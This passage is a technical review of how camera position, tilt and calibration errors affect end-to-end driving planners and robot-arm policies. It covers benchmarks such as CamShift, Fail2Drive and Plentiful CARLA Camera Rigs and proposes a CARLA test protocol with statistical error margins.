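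The detectors in CamShift show a similar pattern. PETR also adds 3D positions to its image features, and its score fell from 43.6 to 14.9 on the new rig. BEVFormer lost far less. It starts from a fixed grid of places around the car, uses the camera values to calculate where each place appears in the images, and collects the features there. The camera values determine which features it collects but are not part of the features themselves. Embacher and colleagues think this explains its robustness. The detectors differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it supports Hashimoto and colleagues' proposal to have planners build a 3D or top-down representation that does not depend on the camera's position.

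It is doubtful that a planner still given its old camera positions after the cameras have moved would work on the road, even though its error of 0.51 metres is almost as low as the original. The result is open-loop, so it can't show what happens when the planner acts on its own slightly wrong picture of the scene. A low error is also weak evidence that a planner has correctly located what is around it, because AD-MLP, which receives only the car's own motion and no images, has an L2 error of 0.29 metres in the same comparison.

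Geometry gives a rough estimate of the consequences. If the cameras are moved a metre forward and the old values stay in use, everything ahead seems a metre closer to the car than it is. The car would stop a metre early behind a queue, which is harmless, but it would stop a metre late if the cameras had moved backwards instead. On a bend with a 100-metre radius, the forward shift makes the simple steering law put the car about 10 centimetres too far towards the inside if it steers by the lane centre 10 metres ahead, and 30 centimetres if it looks 30 metres ahead. The offsets settle at these values instead of growing.

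So for a one-metre forward shift, the old values might well work in closed-loop driving, if the planner otherwise handles the new images. They would be a poor choice for other changes. Lowering the cameras by 0.7 metres without updating the values would make the labels place the road surface 0.7 metres too high. A 10-degree tilt would make them place an object 30 metres ahead about 5 metres too high or too low. The old values help only when the planner gains more from the familiar pattern than it loses from the reduced accuracy. A simulator test in which the planner drives with the old values and then with the new ones would show which work better for each kind of change.

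### A robot-arm study with varied cameras

Hashimoto and colleagues' result does not mean that 3D position labels are a bad idea. A September 2026 study of robot arms found them the best of several ways to provide camera information, but its policies trained with many camera positions. Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies in Visual Imitation Learning*, trained policies to copy demonstrations of tasks such as opening a cabinet. In the main simulated experiments, they placed the cameras at random for each demonstration and kept most of the network the same while they changed how it received the camera information:

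| Camera information | Cabinet, fixed cameras | Cabinet, varied cameras | Average of three tasks, varied cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 39.5 | 44.1 |
| Line of sight for each pixel | 63.6 | 39.5 | 43.4 |
| Scene redrawn from fixed virtual cameras | 59.1 | 52.8 | 48.9 |
| 3D position of each image patch | 69.1 | 64.4 | 63.5 |

The cabinet scores show how far the arm opened the door, as a percentage of how far the expert program opened it. The average also includes success rates for two other tasks.

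Providing the lines of sight, which encode where the camera is and where it points, did not help when the cameras varied. Redrawing the scene did better, and 3D positions did best on average, though not on every task. These positions are relative to the robot, and the network attaches them to the gripper and its planned movements as well as to the image patches. It can therefore compare where an object is with where the gripper will go without first working out the camera's position.

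The ranking was the same when the group moved the cameras outside the training range in the cabinet task, with scores of 29.8 for lines of sight, 45.6 for redrawn scenes and 51.4 for 3D positions. The best policy still scored 13 points lower than it did with cameras inside the range.

A robot arm works close to its cameras, and the one in this study received depth as well as colour images. The simulated depth was exact, and performance fell as Nakura and colleagues added noise to it. A car with only cameras has to estimate depth over much longer distances, so the advantage of 3D positions could be smaller for driving. But the study makes it more plausible that Hashimoto and colleagues' planner failed because its training lacked variety.

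### Fitting new perception to an existing policy

A carmaker that changes its cameras could also train a new perception network for the new rig and keep the old policy. The difficulty is that the policy reads the perception network's internal features, a long list of numbers whose meaning depends on how that network happened to train. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, a paper from June 2026, insert a small conversion layer between the two. If $p_2$ is the new perception network, $T$ the conversion and $\pi_1$ the old policy, the car's action for an observation $o$ is

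$$a=\pi_1\big(T(p_2(o))\big)$$

Only $T$ changes during this step. Its simplest version is a linear formula fitted to 2,048 pairs of feature lists that the old and new networks produced for the same moments. The better version applies a small learned mixture of 32 feature channels at every position of a top-down map. It is trained on the same kind of labels as the perception networks.

The group tested it in CARLA on routes of about 300 metres, with a right turn at a junction without traffic lights and a merge into dense traffic. The old rig had four cameras and a lidar, and the new one had six cameras and a lidar in different positions.

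| System | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Old perception, old policy | 98.58 |
| New perception, old policy, no conversion | 15.31 |
| With linear conversion | 43.79 |
| With learned mixture | 91.19 |
| New perception, retrained policy | 97.56 |

The learned mixture took 0.91 hours to fit, compared with 22.18 hours to retrain the policy, and needed no new driving in the simulator. The 0.91 hours excludes training the new perception network, which learned from nearly 40,000 labelled samples from the new rig. The carmaker therefore still has to collect data with the new cameras.

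The score of 15.31 is a misleading measure of how much a sensor change harms driving. When Li and colleagues kept the same sensors and retrained the perception network from a different random start, the score without conversion was 34.91. Most of the drop in score therefore occurs even when no camera has moved, because the retrained network arranges its features differently.

The policy in this experiment learned by trial and error rather than by imitation. The conversion should not depend on that, since it only has to reproduce the features the old policy expects. But an imitation policy may react differently to any remaining error. The lidar could also help the conversion, because it measures the scene's geometry directly from both rigs. A test with cameras alone, and with a change of only height or pitch, would be more informative about camera mounting.

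### When the camera values are wrong

If a correction in this section uses the camera's angles or position, any error in those values reaches the network. A rotation warp, for example, leaves in the image whatever tilt the calibration missed. Even the 0.2-degree error that NVIDIA's self-calibration may leave would misplace a point 30 metres away by about 2 metres under the fixed-row rule. An uncorrected one-degree tilt would misplace it by far more.

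A sign error in the correction is worse than no correction. If the camera points one degree down and the software corrects in the wrong direction, the network receives an image tilted by two degrees, and the point at 30 metres looks 100 metres away. Papers and software packages define positive pitch differently, so this mistake is easy to make when combining them.

*Extrinsic Camera Calibration*, a tutorial chapter, shows the effect of wrong camera angles in a closed-loop driving simulation. A neural network detects the lane, a geometric calculation turns the result into a path, and a controller steers along it. With correct angles, the car stayed within about 5 centimetres of the lane centre, apart from one brief detection error. Without pitch and yaw calibration, it drifted to about 40 centimetres off-centre and stayed there. The steering law predicts such a constant offset for a yaw error.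 A learned policy might not drift by the same amount, because this system calculates its path explicitly, but a planner that relies on supplied camera angles could make the same kind of mistake.

A pitch error would affect Hashimoto and colleagues' position labels differently from the fixed-row rule. If the depth estimate stays correct, a one-degree pitch error hardly changes the calculated distance of a point 30 metres away but places the point half a metre too high or too low. Keeping the distance nearly correct could be an advantage for judging gaps and stopping distances. However, Depth Anything 3 also receives the camera values, so a wrong pitch might disturb its depth estimates. The group did not test either effect with small errors.

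Training can include deliberate calibration errors. For their test on a real arm, Nakura and colleagues added random errors to the recorded camera positions and angles, typically 5 millimetres and 0.5 degrees for the outer cameras and 15 millimetres and 2 degrees for the wrist camera. In simulation, a policy trained without such errors tolerated about 1 centimetre and 1 degree of error, the amount they expect on a real robot. A driving planner could be trained in the same way, with errors that match those of its calibration software. It would then rely less on the exact values supplied, though it might also plan slightly less accurately when they are right.

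Self-calibration alone can't handle a large change in how the cameras are mounted. NVIDIA's software has to start from an orientation and a position close to the true ones. It can correct for a mount that has sagged or twisted, but after a move from an SUV to a subcompact, someone must first enter the new camera position. Otherwise the calibration starts outside its design range, and the planner may receive a wrong height or forward position for the life of the car.

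## Tests that would reveal these weaknesses

A carmaker that adopts any of these corrections needs to test whether it works, and a steady score across camera positions is not enough evidence. A planner that hardly uses its camera will also score steadily, and a fragile one may do so by luck on a handful of routes. The published results on camera position don't rule out either possibility.

### Planners that hardly use the camera

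AD-MLP has the lowest L2 error of the planners on the viewpoint benchmark of Cho and colleagues, at 0.29 metres. Its error is the same for every camera position because it receives no images. It plans from the car's recent path and its ego status, which includes measurements such as speed and acceleration. In the closed-loop test in CARLA, its results were also the same for every camera position, but it covered only 33 percent of the average route and had a driving score of 13.59.

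Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, explain how a planner without images can do well on recorded data. The car drives roughly straight in 73.9 percent of nuScenes, so continuing its current motion is usually nearly right. Going straight at the current speed gives an L2 error of 0.83 metres. A small network that receives only ego status and a driving command has an error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a full planner with six cameras, when it also receives ego status.

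The group then altered VAD's inputs one at a time:

| Input to VAD | L2 error | Collision rate | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 |
| Artificial rain in the images | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0 |
| Normal images, speed value halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 |

Rain adds only 8 centimetres to the L2 error, but this is not evidence of robustness, because removing the images altogether adds only 9. By this measure, rain destroyed nearly everything the cameras contributed. However, the collision rate rises with blank images but not with rain, so the planner evidently still gets something useful from the rainy images, which L2 error measures poorly.

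Cho and colleagues seem to have tested a different version of VAD. Its L2 error of 0.72 metres matches that of a version in which ego status enters the bird's-eye-view module but not the planning module. Li and colleagues measured an error of 1.25 metres for VAD without any ego status. The version in the viewpoint benchmark therefore still gets much of its accuracy from information about the car's motion, which may be why raising, lowering or shifting the cameras hardly changed its L2 error.

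BEV-Planner, a simple planner that Li and colleagues built for comparison, must receive camera images, although a note under the results table of Hashimoto and colleagues lists it with AD-MLP as a planner that receives none. Its collision rate rises from 0.22 to 0.76 percent when the cameras tilt by 10 degrees, and its driving score in CARLA falls from 17.25 to between 7.30 and 8.51 when they move. Its L2 error stays between 0.54 and 0.59 metres throughout, so someone who looked only at that column could wrongly conclude that BEV-Planner ignores its cameras or copes well with moving them.

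Running every planner on blank images as well would be an easy control. If the error hardly rises, the test has little power to reveal a camera problem. Misleading images can be much worse than none, so the blank-image score is not an upper limit on the harm. World4Drive's error after the forward shift is 7.10 metres, more than eight times that of driving straight on.

Counting how many planned paths cross the edge of the road also helps, because L2 error alone can favour a model whose paths cross it more often. When Li and colleagues trained BEV-Planner to recognise map elements as well, its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but the share of paths that crossed a road edge fell from 4.26 to 2.60 percent.

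### Rendering the original view as well

In the viewpoint benchmark, the images from moved cameras are rendered from a 3D reconstruction, but those from the original position seem to be the real photographs. VAD's errors on the original view at one, two and three seconds are within a centimetre of those Li and colleagues report on real nuScenes images. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Hashimoto and colleagues report scores for a re-rendered original view, so every comparison between the original and a moved camera changes both the camera position and the kind of image.

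The published scores put a rough upper limit on the error caused by rendering flaws. If the flaws add the same amount to a planner's error at every camera position, and moving the camera never reduces that error, then they can add no more than the smallest increase measured for that planner. This is 0.05 metres for SparseDrive and 0.10 metres for DiffusionDrive, both at +5 degrees. DiffusionDrive's error rises by 0.89 metres when the cameras are a metre higher, so flaws that add at most 0.10 metres can't be the main cause.

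The first assumption is doubtful, however, because rendering flaws tend to grow as the camera moves away from the recorded path. *ReCamDriving* (2025) found that the consistency of views from three earlier methods fell sharply as the camera moved further sideways. At small displacements the flaws may be slight, but the effect to be measured is also small, so a loss of 5 centimetres could come entirely from the rendering.

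Rendering the original position and using those images as the reference would remove most of this ambiguity, which does not arise in CARLA. When Embacher and colleagues did something similar for object detectors, BEVDet lost nearly half its score even though the camera had not changed. A stricter control needs real images from the new position. According to *MV2* (2026), most tests of rendering quality lack such images because they hold out one frame in every few from a drive, and so test only points along the same path. *MV2* instead uses images from several vehicles. A carmaker could mount a second camera at the new position on one test car and compare the planner's output on its real images with the output on rendered ones.

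### How little two routes can show

Cho and colleagues ran their CARLA test on 20 percent of Town05 Short. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) and *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (2022) both describe this set as 10 routes of 100 to 500 metres. If Cho and colleagues used the same set, they tested on two routes totalling at most one kilometre.

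In a two-route test, hitting one pedestrian on an otherwise perfect drive halves the score for that route and lowers the average by 25 points. VR-Drive scored exactly 75.00 at +5 degrees, with 100 percent route completion. With the original cameras, its score was 15.00 points below its route completion, which matches the deduction for running one red light on a completed route. Other combinations of infractions could give the same figures, but the difference between the two scores may reflect only one pedestrian collision at +5 degrees and one red-light violation with the original cameras.

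Driving scores vary between repeated runs of the same test. In *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, Klingner, Müller and colleagues tested versions of TransFuser three times each on 10 long routes in Town05. The standard deviation of the driving score was 2.6 to 4.8 points for these versions and 7.2 for the expert program. They note that CARLA runs can't be repeated exactly, so fixing the random seed does not remove this variation.

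A standard deviation of 5 points over 10 routes implies about $5\sqrt{10}\approx16$ points for a single drive. If $\sigma$ is this single-drive value and each of two conditions gets $n$ drives, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

For two routes driven once each, this is 16 points, so the 95 percent margin is about 31 points either way. The estimate is crude because it applies the noise of long routes to short ones. VR-Drive's better scores with moved cameras are well within the margin. The baseline's individual losses of 28 to 41 points are close to the margin. Its losses over the four larger displacements average about 33 points, with a margin of 25, so the harm is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

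More test driving has limited benefit. TransFuser's spread of 5.7 points comes from a set of 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, according to *M2DA* (2024). Klingner and colleagues found that on long routes a single event, such as a car getting stuck, can dominate the result. They also found that routes with only one junction were often too easy, so results on them didn't predict how well a policy would do elsewhere. A medium-sized set of short routes was the best compromise when computing time was limited.

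Chance in training also affects scores. The same network, trained twice on the same data with different random seeds, scored 17.5 and 26.3. A study that tilts the camera of one trained policy can ignore this variation, but a study that claims a new training method is more robust needs to train each policy several times with different seeds.

### Showing the same scene twice

A better way to reduce noise is to change one thing and keep the rest of the scene the same. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) do this for camera rigs in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*. Their benchmark, Plentiful CARLA Camera Rigs, contains 115 scenes of 30 seconds each. They recorded all the traffic's movements, then replayed them for each of 14 rigs, so every rig recorded the same events. Five of the rigs are variants of a basic SUV rig that change only the cameras' rotation,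 position, field of view or number. Others belong to vehicles as different as a sports car and a fire engine.

The group trained four object detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. Three of the four almost completely failed when the field of view changed. When one detector was trained on a mixture of six rigs, with the total amount of data unchanged, it was still 38 to 71 percent less accurate on three new rigs than when it was trained on the same rig it was tested on.

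Bader and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the differences between two rigs, and concluded that camera position matters most. The evidence for this is mixed. They based the conclusion on the formula's weights, but the differences are in raw units, and a weight per metre can't be compared with a weight per unit of angle. Removing the position term made the predictions much worse for one detector but hardly changed them for two others, which depended much more on the field-of-view term.

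No policy drives in this benchmark, and nobody has published planning results on it. It could still be a useful open-loop test, because it includes the car's recorded path and has no reconstructed images. The scenes cover 13 kinds of weather, but the published results aren't broken down by weather, so it is unknown whether a change of rig does more harm in rain.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applies the same idea to closed-loop driving. It uses 100 pairs of short CARLA routes, and the two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic. The second route adds one unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a construction site without its usual warning sign. Seven learned policies drove all the routes with three random seeds, and their success rates were on average 22.8 percent lower on the altered routes.

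A rule-based expert with full knowledge of the scene still succeeded on 95.3 percent of the altered routes, so the routes are drivable. The planner from *PlanT 2.0* (2025) receives the true positions of objects instead of images, yet its success rate fell from 85 to 58 percent. A policy can therefore fail on an altered route for reasons unrelated to vision. The size of the drop also depends on the score used. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8 percent, while its success rate fell by 19.7 percent.

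*Fail2Drive* changes neither the camera nor the weather. Its closest test is a stop sign partly hidden by a snow texture. But the same pairs of routes would work for testing a tilted camera, with the tilt as the only difference between the two routes in each pair.

Yang and colleagues, whose darkened images made some policies plan to drive faster, also tested whether plans change when nothing requires it. They erased pedestrians who were not in the way and measured the average distance $D$ between the plans before and after. The score is

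$$SP=e^{-D/0.5\,\mathrm{m}}$$

so a plan that stays the same scores 1. SimLingo scored 0.44, which corresponds to a shift of about 41 centimetres, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.84, or about 9 centimetres. A policy that never notices pedestrians would also score 1, so the group ran a second test on cases where the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of that person. Showing the pedestrian produced a real avoiding movement in only 15 of 787 such cases.

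Erasing a pedestrian leaves a slightly artificial patch, so they also ran a version of the rendering control in which they pasted similar patches onto empty road. These patches changed the plans only 5 to 17 percent as much as erasing the pedestrian did.

This kind of test may suit camera mounting even better than lighting. Darkness can justify a different plan, but the car's correct path doesn't depend on its camera's pitch, so any change in the plan caused by tilting the camera counts as error. Software can imitate a small tilt by rotating a recorded image, without 3D reconstruction. The test could also require few images. Yang and colleagues needed no more than 14 to show that darkening shifted the plans more than erasing the pedestrian did, although they needed hundreds to judge how policies respond to danger.

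| Test | Camera mounting | Weather or light | Does the policy drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, nuScenes | large changes | not varied | no |
| Cho and colleagues, CARLA | large changes | not varied | yes, probably on two routes |
| Bader and colleagues | 14 rigs | 13 kinds, not reported separately | no, object detection only |
| Gerstenecker and colleagues | not varied | not varied | yes |
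| Yang and colleagues | not varied | artificial night | no |
| Mallak and Maalouf | not varied | rain, snow and night | yes, for seven seconds |

No published study appears to have tested a driving policy on combinations of camera mounting and weather or light, although CARLA has let users set both since 2017. Robot-arm research has gone further in testing graded camera changes. *Homeward* (2026) moves the camera at five levels of severity and adds a condition in which it drifts while the arm is working. It also runs 2,400 variants with other disturbances and an unmoved camera, which can show whether a remedy for moved cameras worsens performance when the camera is in its correct position.

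### A protocol for small changes

The following design would fill the gap for a policy trained in CARLA with one camera mounting. It uses 100 short routes, matching the number of pairs in *Fail2Drive*, with three runs per route. The routes need bends and stationary traffic, where misjudging distance matters most. The five conditions are a clear day, low sun ahead, heavy rain, fog and a dry night. Fog and night are the most informative pair because fog could make a camera tilt more harmful, while darkness could make it less harmful.

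| Camera | Settings | Weather and light | Drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mounting | 1 | all five | 1,500 |
| Pitch: 0.5°, 1° and 2°, up and down | 6 | all five | 9,000 |
| Height: 5 and 10 cm, up and down | 4 | all five | 6,000 |
| 2° down and 10 cm lower; 2° up and 10 cm higher | 2 | all five | 3,000 |
| Original mounting, blank images | 1 | clear day | 300 |
| Total | | | 19,800 |

In the two combined settings, the distance errors from pitch and height add up. Tilting the camera down while raising it would make the errors partly cancel.

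At the speed Klingner and colleagues report, about 14 minutes per short route, the whole test would take 20 computers a little over nine days. A large vision-language-action model would probably take longer. Before the test starts, someone should check one image from every camera setting to make sure the bonnet or roof does not block the view.

Each offset should stay fixed for a whole route. *NCGR* tests detectors both with fixed errors and with errors redrawn for each sample, and the difference matters even more when a policy drives, because redrawn errors partly cancel out while a bent bracket keeps pushing the car in the same direction. For a planner that receives the camera's position and angles, each drive with a moved camera needs two runs, one with the new values to represent a deliberate remount and one with the old values to represent an unnoticed slip. This adds 18,000 drives.

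Let $S(m,w)$ be the average driving score with mounting $m$ in weather $w$, and let $0$ stand for the original mounting. The loss from moving the camera is

$$\Delta(m,w)=S(0,w)-S(m,w)$$

With 300 drives per combination and the same estimated standard deviation of 16 points for a single drive, the 95 percent margin on each loss is about 2.6 points. The runs with the original mounting will test that estimate. Pairing the routes removes differences between routes, but not the randomness of the traffic on each run.

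The tolerance has to be set before the test. With a limit of 5 points, the policy passes a combination if the whole interval around the loss lies below 5, and fails if the whole interval lies above 5. Any other combination is undecided and needs more runs. Under this rule, a policy can't pass merely because a small, noisy test showed no significant difference. Even for a policy that loses nothing, about two of the 60 combinations would be undecided by chance.

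To find out whether bad weather makes a moved camera worse, one compares the losses:

$$I(m,w)=\Delta(m,w)-\Delta(m,\text{clear})$$

Testing whether a 2-degree tilt lowers the score more in fog than on a clear day involves four averages instead of two, so the margin of error is wider, at about 3.6 points. The test could detect a drop that is 10 points larger in fog, but not one that is 2 points larger.

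A five-point limit is generous because hitting a vehicle takes 40 points off a completed route, so a policy could hit one extra vehicle every eight routes and stay within it. The test therefore also needs measurements that can reveal worse driving before it causes a collision, such as the car's distance from the lane centre on bends and the gap it leaves when it stops behind traffic. A car 1.85 metres wide has about 80 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so 10 centimetres of extra offset would be a reasonable limit. The earlier flat-road calculation for a one-degree downward tilt on a bend implies that a policy that steers by the road 10 metres ahead would pass, while one that steers by the road 30 metres ahead would fail, perhaps without hitting anything.
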